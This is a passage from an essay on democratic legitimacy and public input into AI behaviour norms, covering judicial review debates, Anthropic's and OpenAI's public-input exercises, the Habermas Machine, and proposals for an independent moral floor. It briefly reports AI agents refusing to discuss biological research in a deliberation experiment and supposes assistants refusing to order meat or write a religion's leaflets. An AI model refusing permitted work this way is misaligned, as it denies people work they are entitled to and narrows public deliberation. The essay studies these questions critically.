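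*In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that this is not enough, because anyone who cares about rights has to weigh the loss in fairness against any gain in results, and Waldron would have to show that the gain is too small. A defender of courts could add that some mistakes are worse than others. Criminal trials let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, and a country might likewise require both parliament and a court to approve any law that limits a basic liberty. This argument only works for liberties that are safe as long as parliament passes no new law. If parliament passes a law to stop landlords evicting travellers, a court that strikes it down hurts the people the extra veto was supposed to protect.

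Waldron's argument also applies only to societies with working democratic institutions and courts, in which most people are committed to individual and minority rights and disagree about those rights in good faith. He allows that judicial review may be necessary where prejudice about sex, race or religion distorts a country's legislation. But somebody has to judge whether the members who voted for the caravan ban were mistaken in good faith or prejudiced against travellers, and this would be difficult without some view about what people owe travellers.

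Another way to limit judges is to have them protect the democratic procedure without judging its results. Zurn's *Deliberative Democracy and Constitutional Review* (2002) compares theories of this kind with theories that let judges enforce substantive values. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely argued that courts should keep political participation open and protect minorities whom prejudice had shut out of it. Zurn thinks Ely is right to make legitimacy depend on procedure but wrong to treat democracy as adding up what people already want. He prefers Habermas's account, in which courts protect the conditions under which citizens can make law by reasoning together.

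Ely's court would probably uphold the caravan ban, since the travellers had a full hearing and the members were sincere. Habermas's court would find the case harder. He thinks citizens need equal individual liberties, among other rights, to govern themselves by law, so the judges could ask whether a ban that affects only one group leaves everyone equally free. But parliament spent a year debating much the same question. A court that guards the procedure in this broad sense will often have to judge results too, and Waldron could object to it just as strongly. Zurn himself sees a lingering threat of judicial paternalism in Habermas's account, because he thinks Habermas is too relaxed about leaving this job to unaccountable judges. He looks for other institutions that could do it.

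### What each view can say about the ban

Waldron, as a citizen, can call the caravan ban unjust and vote against it, but he can't say that its opponents are entitled to have judges overturn it unless his conditions fail. Estlund can say much the same, and can add that if democracy did no better than chance, the travellers would have much less reason to obey. A nihilist has no complaint about the ban. Someone who thinks rights are unknowable can complain only about how parliament passed it, and by assumption parliament passed it fairly.

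Peter can fault the ban's legitimacy if the members listened politely but discounted everything the travellers told them. If they gave that testimony proper weight, she has to count the ban as legitimate. She can still call it unjust, but her theory of legitimacy gives her no reason to.

Saffon and Urbinati's answer depends on what equal liberty includes. If it covers only the freedoms people need to take part in politics, the ban doesn't violate it, because the travellers can still vote, speak and organise. Suppose parliament then passes a second law by an equally fair procedure, taking the vote away from anyone without a permanent address. Saffon and Urbinati can condemn this law, because the people it affects no longer have an equal chance to repeal it.

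The second law is itself a result, even if they could describe it as damage to the procedure instead, and they can see what is wrong with it without asking how parliament passed it. A unanimous vote after a perfect debate would not make it acceptable. Equal political liberty is therefore a standard independent of actual deliberation, even though it is also built into the procedure. It also seems to be a standard of *justice*, because the travellers who lost the vote have a complaint about how others have treated them, not just about a badly designed electoral system. The philosopher Thomas Christiano openly accepts this in his theory of democracy. Brettschneider explains in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority* that Christiano starts from a principle of public equality and derives from it both the democratic and the liberal rights that justice demands.

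If equal liberty also includes the freedom to live as one chooses, Saffon and Urbinati can also condemn the caravan ban. But they would then be using equal liberty to judge much ordinary legislation, something they object to when others do it. The narrow reading, which leaves that freedom out, fits their theory better. On that reading, though, they can tell the travellers only that they lost fairly and may try again, even if the travellers lose every vote for fifty years.

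## What organisers of public input on AI behaviour did with the results

Organisers who ask the public how an AI system should behave receive some answers that are offensive, unworkable or seemingly dangerous. They have to decide what to do with these, and how much support any answer needs before they adopt it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each explained in some detail how they decided.

### Anthropic's public constitution

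Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses the principles in its constitution to decide which of two responses is better. Anthropic normally chooses the principles, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to collect them from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* what was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained this way on public input.

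A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the organisers match for race. The organisers also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. That reason is sensible, but the filter excluded people whom AI systems may also affect.

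The participants used a website called Polis, where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. People had to vote on 30 statements before they could add any, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person.

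Participants on Polis mostly voted, although Huang and colleagues call it a platform for online deliberation. Someone who disliked a statement could vote against it or write a competing one, but could not ask its author for a reason. Participants might have changed their minds after reading others' statements, but nobody had to justify anything to them.

During moderation, the organisers cut the 1,127 statements to 275, using criteria they had set beforehand. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, too badly phrased to understand, hateful, offensive or irrelevant. Where they could, they reworded statements instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

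People can still vote on the original when a duplicate is removed, but they never get to vote on a statement that an organiser has judged offensive and removed. "Irrelevant" was also a broader category than it sounds. The organisers used it to drop "The AI should report illegal activity", a serious proposal about how AI should behave, because training a chatbot on a rewritten constitution does not give it any way to report a crime.

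### The rule for choosing statements

Huang and colleagues chose statements by a score called *group-aware consensus* to guard against a large group imposing its preferences on a small one, which simple majority rule would have allowed. Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. The score is 1 if everyone agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

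The percentages below are invented, but the overall figures use the real sizes of the two groups. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.723.

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | In the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
| 98% | 40% | 78% | 0.39 | No |

The first two statements have the same overall support, but only the first passes. To pass, a statement needed roughly 85 per cent support in both groups, or more in one to offset less in the other.

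The organisers arrived at the 85 per cent cut-off by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, not by deciding how much agreement was enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the public's would have included statements with less support.

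*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern. The actual rule was stricter, since a statement with 78 per cent support could fail. But it protects only the groups that the software finds, and a small minority may not form a group of its own. Suppose a statement singles out a religion whose members make up 3 per cent of both opinion groups, and everyone else agrees with the statement. Its score would be 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, close to the highest score of any real statement (0.96).

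Few of the 275 statements were very divisive. For the median statement, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. That figure covers only the statements left after moderation.

The organisers then merged similar statements, so that an idea submitted by several people did not count for more, and turned each one into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They did not rank the instructions, and they left the trained model to balance any that conflicted. This is a large omission for a norm of justice, because nearly everyone can agree that an AI system should be both honest and kind and still disagree about what it should do when it can't be both.

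### What difference the public's principles made

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on being objective, impartial and easy to understand. It also included a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacked. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's were more often about avoiding bad behaviour.

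Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but they favoured the model with Anthropic's principles on harmlessness by a barely statistically significant margin.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models relied on stereotypes when a question did not contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might give only the ages of two people and ask which of them is bad with computers. The model with the public's principles was less biased on all nine dimensions tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the principle about accessibility.

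On a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give a political opinion, which people answering a survey seldom do. Declining is consistent with what the participants asked for, since people with strong views may still want a chatbot to be impartial.

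None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but it is only one example. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

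### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and declined

In early 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input in future, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August it published the results of a fuller exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants had to be able to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

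Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained the ranking. They also scored criteria for a good response and wrote some of their own. They did not discuss anything with one another or read OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. If the figure counts pairs of responses, agreement by chance would be 50 per cent. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

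The 80 per cent agreement is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec. As OpenAI points out, the Spec says the assistant should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and different readings of that sentence would lead to different rankings. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect what people tend to like rather than what the Spec requires.

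OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the first, an AI model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred, for example, that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

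OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the participants' preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way, practical limits, and risks that the data could not show, such as mass manipulation. It separated clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of priority, especially platform-level rules, which OpenAI sets itself.

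OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives an example of an adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI held back:

- *Adopted:* a clarification about political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate people. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, whatever the topic, party or politician.
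- *Declined:* more tailored political content. Many participants favoured it, but OpenAI thought that it carried substantial risks of large-scale political targeting of individuals.
- *Deferred:* erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI said that it had already intended to allow it, but that it needed more research and product work on safeguards first.

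Under the new wording, the assistant may write a speech urging voters in general to support a candidate. The participants who favoured tailored content also wanted it to help with requests such as a letter to persuade retired nurses in one town. OpenAI accepted the part of their view that fitted its existing policy. LLMBase, an AI news site, similarly concludes that organisations can more readily adopt public input that agrees with their existing values.

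OpenAI gave different reasons for the two refusals. It rejected tailored political content because of what might happen if very many people used it, which a participant ranking four responses to one prompt had no reason to consider. On erotica, it said that it agreed with the participants about everything but timing. OpenAI did not overrule a considered judgment about the risks in either case, because it had not asked for one. It admits, for example, that people judged erotica without having to think about children's safety. If they had discussed that, they might have agreed with OpenAI or supported erotica with particular safeguards.

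OpenAI says that a key goal was to make its way of shaping AI behaviour more legitimate, and that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. It has also released CoVal, a dataset containing criteria written by members of the public. It says that these criteria represent the participants' perspectives, not its own, and that different prompts, populations and ways of combining answers lead to different criteria. OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

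### The Habermas Machine

Neither company's exercise let participants argue with one another. Meta and Stanford University have held community forums on AI that include discussion, using Fishkin's Deliberative Polls. But moderated discussion is slow and hard to organise for very large groups, so researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using AI to do some of the work.

In 2024 they introduced a system called the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group of people with different opinions might all endorse. They tested it on general political questions, and not specifically on norms for AI. Several of its makers explain how it works in a later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*:

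1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these paragraphs to draft a number of statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winning draft, or a few of the best, goes back to the group.
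5. The members write criticisms, and the system uses them to produce and select revised statements in the same way.

Somebody has to choose the voting rule in step 4, and the choice affects who gets their way. While developing a predecessor of the system, the researchers compared rules that used scores instead of rankings. A utilitarian rule gives everyone's score equal weight, while a rule they called Rawlsian considers only the least satisfied member. Suppose five people would score one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another draft 6 each. The utilitarian rule picks the first draft because its total is 37 rather than 30. The Rawlsian rule picks the second because its lowest score is 6 rather than 1. Tessler and colleagues say the designers could also adjust the rule to give minorities extra weight.

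*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that the tests involved more than 5,700 participants, over 56 per cent of whom preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than that, so the machine did not succeed just by pleasing the majority.

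The 56 per cent preference for the machine's statements over those of human mediators is a modest advantage. The machine's speed may matter more, since it took seconds and the mediators took minutes. The figure also measures only which statement people liked better. They may have preferred one because it reflected a reason that convinced them, or because it was too vague for anyone to object to.

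Critics have questioned whether the Habermas Machine deserves its name. Zaghouani summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal around which deliberation should be organised.

Volpe's reading needs some qualification, because Habermas does test norms by whether everyone could accept them. But Habermas's distinction between being convinced and striking a bargain supports Volpe's main point. The Habermas Machine searches for wording that people will endorse, whatever their reasons. Its users write to the machine and not to each other, so they don't have to answer objections. A group could use it to find out what its members already agree on and then start arguing, which would be closer to what Habermas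 had in mind.

Zaghouani also reports Palomo Hernández's (2025) view that the system's target, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The example of the utilitarian and Rawlsian rules supports this view. Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, giving people from under-represented groups more challenges, and requiring people to ratify the final text.

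Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, doubt that agreement is the right goal for questions such as abortion, where each side may have a coherent view and there may be no principled middle ground. They acknowledge that the Habermas Machine doesn't simply push people towards the middle. They propose instead a tool, based on John Stuart Mill's defence of disagreement, that presents one person with a serious opposing opinion to help them clarify their own values. This could be useful before a public exercise but would not replace one, because a developer still has to decide how its assistant will respond to a request about abortion, even if the public never agrees.

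### AI agents that stand in for the public

A more radical way to include more people is to let AI systems deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy question, then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy. The researchers hope this would let people contribute to many more decisions, including technical decisions and those that depend on information a company can't make public.

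In the first experiment, the agents represented simulated people. They held 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, and all of them ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real people disagree about such things, so this result is weak evidence of what the public would accept. Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents a task with more conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

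They measured a person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one that person wanted. They calculated the match by adding up the differences between the two budgets, halving the sum and subtracting the result from 100. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group decides on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40, so the match is 80 out of 100.

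Across 5,947 discussions, simulated people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state the figures they wanted. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents that ran on one developer's model rather than another's. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued analytically or with stories and emotional appeals. Karpowitz and colleagues found that people who talked more seemed more influential, and the agents apparently reproduce some of that inequality. Longer messages may contain more reasons, so some of their extra influence could be deserved, but having an agent speak last does not give a person better reasons.

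Another 53 discussions failed because AI models refused to talk about biological research. The refusals presumably came from safety rules that developers had trained into the models. If people deliberate through such agents, the developers have some control over what the public can discuss, even before an organiser moderates the discussion.

The last experiment involved 746 people in the United States. Each of them went through three processes, in random order:

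| Process | The person's part | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent as stand-in | Gave an interview, and an agent then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues say that the stand-ins closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the results of the questionnaire people filled in after each process. Based on the effect sizes reported for the other measures, the share was about 58 per cent when people compared the three processes directly and 40 per cent for the ratings they gave during the discussions. For perceived fairness, the stand-ins closed 82 per cent of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

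Even the "direct" discussion had only one human in it, so the experiment can't show how agents standing in for people compare with people deliberating together. Participants were evenly split on which of those they would prefer. They generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt that it had been "steamrolled". About 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

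People also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. A person who leaves after the interview has less opportunity to learn from the others. The results measure how people felt about the process, but not how good the budgets were.

### Which standards the organisers applied

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises, the organisers limited what public input could achieve by standards of several kinds:

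| Standard | Example | What the organisers applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | Anthropic's exercise excluded hateful or offensive statements | Contributions, before others could vote on them |
| Feasibility | It also excluded reporting illegal activity, which a constitution cannot bring about | Contributions, before others could vote on them |
| Fairness between groups | It required strong support in both opinion groups | The votes |
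| Safety | OpenAI declined tailored political content and deferred erotica | Proposals, after the participants had finished |
| Company policy | OpenAI was more reluctant to change rules high in the Model Spec | Proposals, after the participants had finished |

The table omits legality because neither organiser cited it as a ground for any refusal described here. Few participants may have asked for anything illegal, or a company's own policies may already exclude it. A legal test would also have been hard to apply to OpenAI's participants, who lived in 19 countries. Kolt and colleagues, who want law to set a minimum for AI behaviour, point out that someone first has to decide whose law applies. It could be the law of the place where the system operates, or where its servers, developer or user are located.

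Anthropic's organisers built standards of civility and fairness between groups into the procedure. They chose the civility standard before anyone took part, and anyone with the published votes can check how they applied the fairness standard. OpenAI's safety review is closer to an independent standard, because reviewers could reject a proposal however many people supported it and however well the exercise had gone. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the reviewers weighed several considerations in private, after they knew what the public wanted. In both exercises the organisers chose the standards without putting them to a vote of the participants.

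Huang and colleagues tested the finished model for social bias, applying another standard that no participant had voted on. They used this test to evaluate the public's constitution, not to decide whether to accept it, and the result was favourable. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what they would have done if the public's principles had made the model more prejudiced.

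## Whether publicly deliberated norms for AI need an independent standard

If the public's principles had made Anthropic's model more prejudiced, Anthropic could have kept them because the public chose them, or rejected them because prejudice is unjust however many people vote for it. Writers on AI disagree about which would be right. Some think norms for AI behaviour get their standing from a fair process. Others want a *floor*, a set of requirements that public input cannot override.

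### The case for fair processes

The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against looking for the true moral theory and building it into machines. Even someone who found that theory could not convince everybody else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. AI systems built on it would impose it on people who reject it, and if the systems were powerful enough, this could become domination. Gabriel therefore asks how people who go on disagreeing could fairly choose principles for AI. He discusses three ways:

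- They could look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate.
- They could ask what people would choose in Rawls's original position, where a *veil of ignorance* hides from them who they are.
- They could combine people's views, preferably through discussion and voting. A vote shows that people have actively endorsed a principle, which Gabriel thinks can make it binding in a way that good arguments alone do not.

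*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the veil in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position were more likely than others to choose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and to endorse those principles on reflection. The difference came from thinking more about fairness, not from politics or attitudes to risk.

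This is good evidence that hiding people's positions changes what they choose. But calling the new choice fairer assumes that people should not favour their own position, so the veil has a built-in standard. The result also depends on what the choosers assume. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that Harsanyi used much the same device and reached utilitarianism, because his chooser had an equal chance of being anybody and maximised expected utility.

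Gabriel assumes that a widely endorsed norm can be wrong. He says developers may need to build in constraints against a practice that is oppressive or harmful to human life, even if a society widely supports it. He also warns that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that we may be doing the same, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), put more weight on the process. They argue that the common view that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless is incomplete, because a request can set several people's interests against one another. They say it also has the wrong kind of justification, because it leaves out the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people the system affects. They think developers should aim for principles that come out of fair processes.

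Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, quote a different argument, by Huang, Papyshev and Wong, who warn that without an inclusive democratic process, AI systems may mainly reflect the interests of particular groups and make existing inequalities worse. This is one of the main arguments for public procedures, and because it is about their results, it relies on a standard for judging which inequalities are bad. That standard cannot simply be whatever the process decides, or an inclusive process could never make inequality worse in the relevant sense.

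### Kazeev and Phan's floor

A fair process may pass on bad values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. An assistant that reflected such views would help an official ask for a bribe. Having people negotiate instead of averaging their preferences might not help, because those who hold such values could write them into the agreement. Kazeev and Phan accept that democratic processes can be legitimate but think the quality of the norms is a separate question.

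Some of their evidence is weaker. For example, they report that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That is a belief about how things work, and many who hold it may hate the use of bribes and connections.

Kazeev and Phan's floor consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence means actually solving the user's problem, and an AI system should pursue it only within the limits set by the other three. For example, an assistant may not exaggerate how well a medicine works, even if patients might then take it more reliably. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean supporting the predictable and impersonal application of rules, not obedience to every statute. Above the floor, they would let AI systems adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to weigh economic growth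 against conservation.

Critics could say that this floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor is judged by something other than what a population wants. Accuracy is judged by the facts, competence by outcomes, honesty by the system's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness by how predictably institutions apply rules.

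The reply works well for accuracy. A vaccine isn't dangerous just because most people in a country think it is. The reply works less well for the claim that accuracy must always come first. Someone might think an assistant should comfort a dying woman who asks whether her estranged son forgave her, even if that means misleading her. The facts about the son don't settle whether the assistant should tell her the truth. Kazeev and Phan admit that committing to external benchmarks is a choice, though one that AI developers have already largely made.

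A more serious problem is that Kazeev and Phan's floor includes no direct requirement of liberty or equality. They want AI systems to reject caste segregation. But by their test, a value is open to local variation if no external benchmark settles it and both sides of the disagreement are compatible with the floor. A town could keep castes in separate streets without lying to anybody, and could apply the rule consistently. Kazeev and Phan could answer that such practices rest on false beliefs or do measurable harm. Often they do, but then the wrong of segregation depends on a mistake or a side effect. To exclude segregation reliably, a floor needs a principle about how people should treat one another, and nobody can defend that principle by showing that it matches a benchmark.

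Neuman argues that calling a model biased requires a view of what equal treatment is, which might be identical treatment, attention to need or making up for past exclusion. He also holds that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just, and that people's preferences are evidence about how AI should behave but not the final test.

### Floors made of rights or laws

Human rights include the principles about how people should be treated that Kazeev and Phan's floor lacks. Gabriel notes that people have defended human rights from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, so a floor of human rights may impose less on people than a single moral theory would. But he sees a trade-off. Most people agree on rights against violence and interference, but these rights only rule out some actions and give an assistant little guidance about the rest. Rights to goods such as health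 care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so what they require of a chatbot is unclear. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks that human rights exist to protect people against standard threats and that these threats change. An AI assistant's refusal to help with one group's writing is mostly a nuisance today, but it might become such a threat if nearly everyone came to write with AI assistants.

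Existing law could also serve as a floor, as Kolt and colleagues propose. An AI system would follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same job, whether or not the law yet applies to AI. Legislatures make these rules in public, voters can replace the legislators, and courts have tested the rules on real disputes. Law is therefore more detailed than most lists of principles, and it has established ways to handle conflicting principles.

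However, the law also comes from a procedure, and a parliament can be as unjust to a minority as a panel can. Kolt and colleagues base their claim about legitimacy on democracies under the rule of law. In a country that bans a religion, an assistant that followed local law would have to help enforce the ban. Using the law as a minimum standard therefore does more to settle who may decide than what is just.

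### What a democratic justification has to prove

Steingrüber and Baum examine the case for public procedures in the most detail. They compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose an AI system's norms, with approaches that defer to moral experts or theories. Developers can use the same training method with either approach. Constitutional AI, for instance, works equally well with principles from philosophers or from the public.

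The case for setting AI norms democratically starts from uncertainty. People disagree about what is right, whether there are moral truths, whether these hold for everyone and how anyone could know them. Norms for AI also have to cover law and manners, such as whether people may stand in the middle of an escalator, and it is unclear how to weigh these against moral considerations. If a developer knew for certain that its assistant ought to refuse a request, it could justify the refusal by showing that it was correct. Without that knowledge there is a *justificatory gap*, which democratic approaches try to fill with the political justification that everyone affected had a say.

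The gap is probably wider in one respect than Steingrüber and Baum suggest. Estlund argued that being correct does not give anyone authority over others. If he is right, a developer that knew its norms were true would still lack the authority to impose them. The gap is narrower in another respect because, as Steingrüber and Baum note, people may be more certain of some moral claims than of others. Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to help a stalker find his victim, so an assistant's refusal to help him does not need a vote to justify it. Such claims are natural candidates for a minimum standard.

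Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for democratic approaches is that they prevent illegitimate coercion. To make it work, a defender has to prove four things:

1. A developer's norms can coerce the people who use its AI.
2. Without a special justification, this coercion would be wrong.
3. A democratic process can supply the justification.
4. Approaches that rely on experts cannot deal with the coercion in some other way.

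Suppose an assistant refuses to order meat. The user can still order it herself or use another assistant, so she is no more coerced than she would be by a shop that sells only vegan food. If the assistant became the only practical way to shop, the refusal would coerce her, and the people coercing her would be those who wrote its norms, much as an abusive husband can coerce his wife by controlling her bank account. Anyone who claims that an assistant's norms are coercive therefore has to show that people depend on that assistant, not just that it sometimes refuses requests.

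The claim that coercion needs a justification is a moral claim, so it is in tension with uncertainty about morality. A defender can say that it is one of the more certain moral claims. But experts may also have their own justification, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty called *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. A developer using this rule estimates how likely each moral view is to be true, scores each action according to each view, and chooses the action with the highest expected score.

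For example, a developer might think there is a 20 per cent chance that helping someone buy meat is seriously wrong, with a score of −10, and an 80 per cent chance that it is useful and harmless, with a score of 2. The expected score of helping is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 2, or −0.4. If refusing scores 0, the assistant should refuse. If the developer lowers the chance that helping is seriously wrong to 10 per cent, the expected score of helping rises to 0.8, and the assistant should help. Gabriel objects to methods of this kind because people who start from different estimates have no reason to accept the answer. The developer can use the calculation to decide what to do given its own doubts, but the calculation doesn't justify applying those doubts to everyone else.

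Defenders of democratic approaches also have trouble with the third claim, because the rules of any democratic procedure rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected might reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem, and it is close to the objection that free and equal deliberation presupposes equal liberty. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) describes a French project that faces this problem in practice. The project evaluates language models for use in citizen participation against five democratic principles, which the researchers have to defend before they can judge any platform.

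The bootstrapping problem shows that an organiser who gives everyone an equal vote has already taken a position on how people should treat one another. That doesn't make public input pointless, and it can help to justify a minimum standard for the results. If the organiser gives equal votes because nobody's interests count for less than anyone else's, the same reason counts against a result that treats some people's interests as worth less. The organiser can reject that result without appealing to an expert or an outside moral theory.

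People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum worry that they will agree only on minimal norms, and that the coercion will return when someone has to fill in the details. Gabriel reports that Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of principles for AI ethics and found that they converged on five ideas, including transparency and fairness, but differed over what these meant. Everyone can agree on fairness if nobody specifies whether it concerns only how a system treats people or also who profits from it. A majority vote could settle such details, but the minority would then have to live under norms it had rejected. Defenders of deliberation would need to explain why losing a vote is better than being overruled by experts.

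Experts might also be able to prevent coercion by making sure that people can always choose between several AI systems with different norms. Nobody would then be coerced, so no vote would be needed to justify coercion. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that expert judgment and public input may each be insufficient alone. For at least some uses they favour a mixture of the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems whose norms are too similar. In one version, experts could veto particular reasons that the public gives. This would set a minimum requirement for those reasons, and the experts would need some standard for deciding when to use the veto.

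### How a developer differs from a state

Most arguments about democratic procedures assume a state with citizens, territory and laws. An AI developer lacks some of these features, and the differences strengthen the case for an independent standard in some ways and weaken it in others.

A state usually knows who its citizens are, even if it excludes people unjustly, but an AI developer has no settled public. Its public might be its users, the residents of its home country or everyone its systems affect. A panel of American adults can hardly authorise norms for people in Kenya, but a worldwide panel would let people decide about places they know little about. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that a private company's claim to rightful authority remains fragile without a link to an identifiable political community. The lack of a settled public strengthens the need for an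 independent standard, because somebody has to choose the public before it can decide anything, and people left out of it need some ground for complaint other than its vote.

Users can leave an AI system much more easily than they can leave a country. If one assistant out of six refuses to help with a religion's leaflets, members of that religion can use the other five. This weakens the need to justify the refusal as an exercise of power, but it has much less effect on whether the refusal is just. A baker who serves everyone except the members of one religion wrongs them even if another baker works next door. Switching also doesn't help if all six developers consult similar panels and get similar answers.

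People who never use an AI system can still be harmed by its norms. If a landlord uses an assistant to write threatening letters to his tenant, she has not chosen the assistant and can't avoid it by choosing another. The argument from coercion does not cover her well, since Steingrüber and Baum develop it for users. A panel of users might also decide that assistants should write whatever their users want, which would allow the landlord's letters. These effects on non-users strengthen the need for an independent standard, and they support Gabriel and Keeling's demand that developers justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects.

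Finally, a developer can usually decide whether to adopt a panel's results, whereas a parliament's vote normally becomes law. This makes a bad result less dangerous, because the developer can reject it. But the developer can also reject a good result that would cost it money, and then advertise the results it does adopt as the public's choice. An independent standard is therefore less necessary as protection from the panel but more necessary as protection from the developer. It can protect against the developer only if the developer publishes it before the panel meets.

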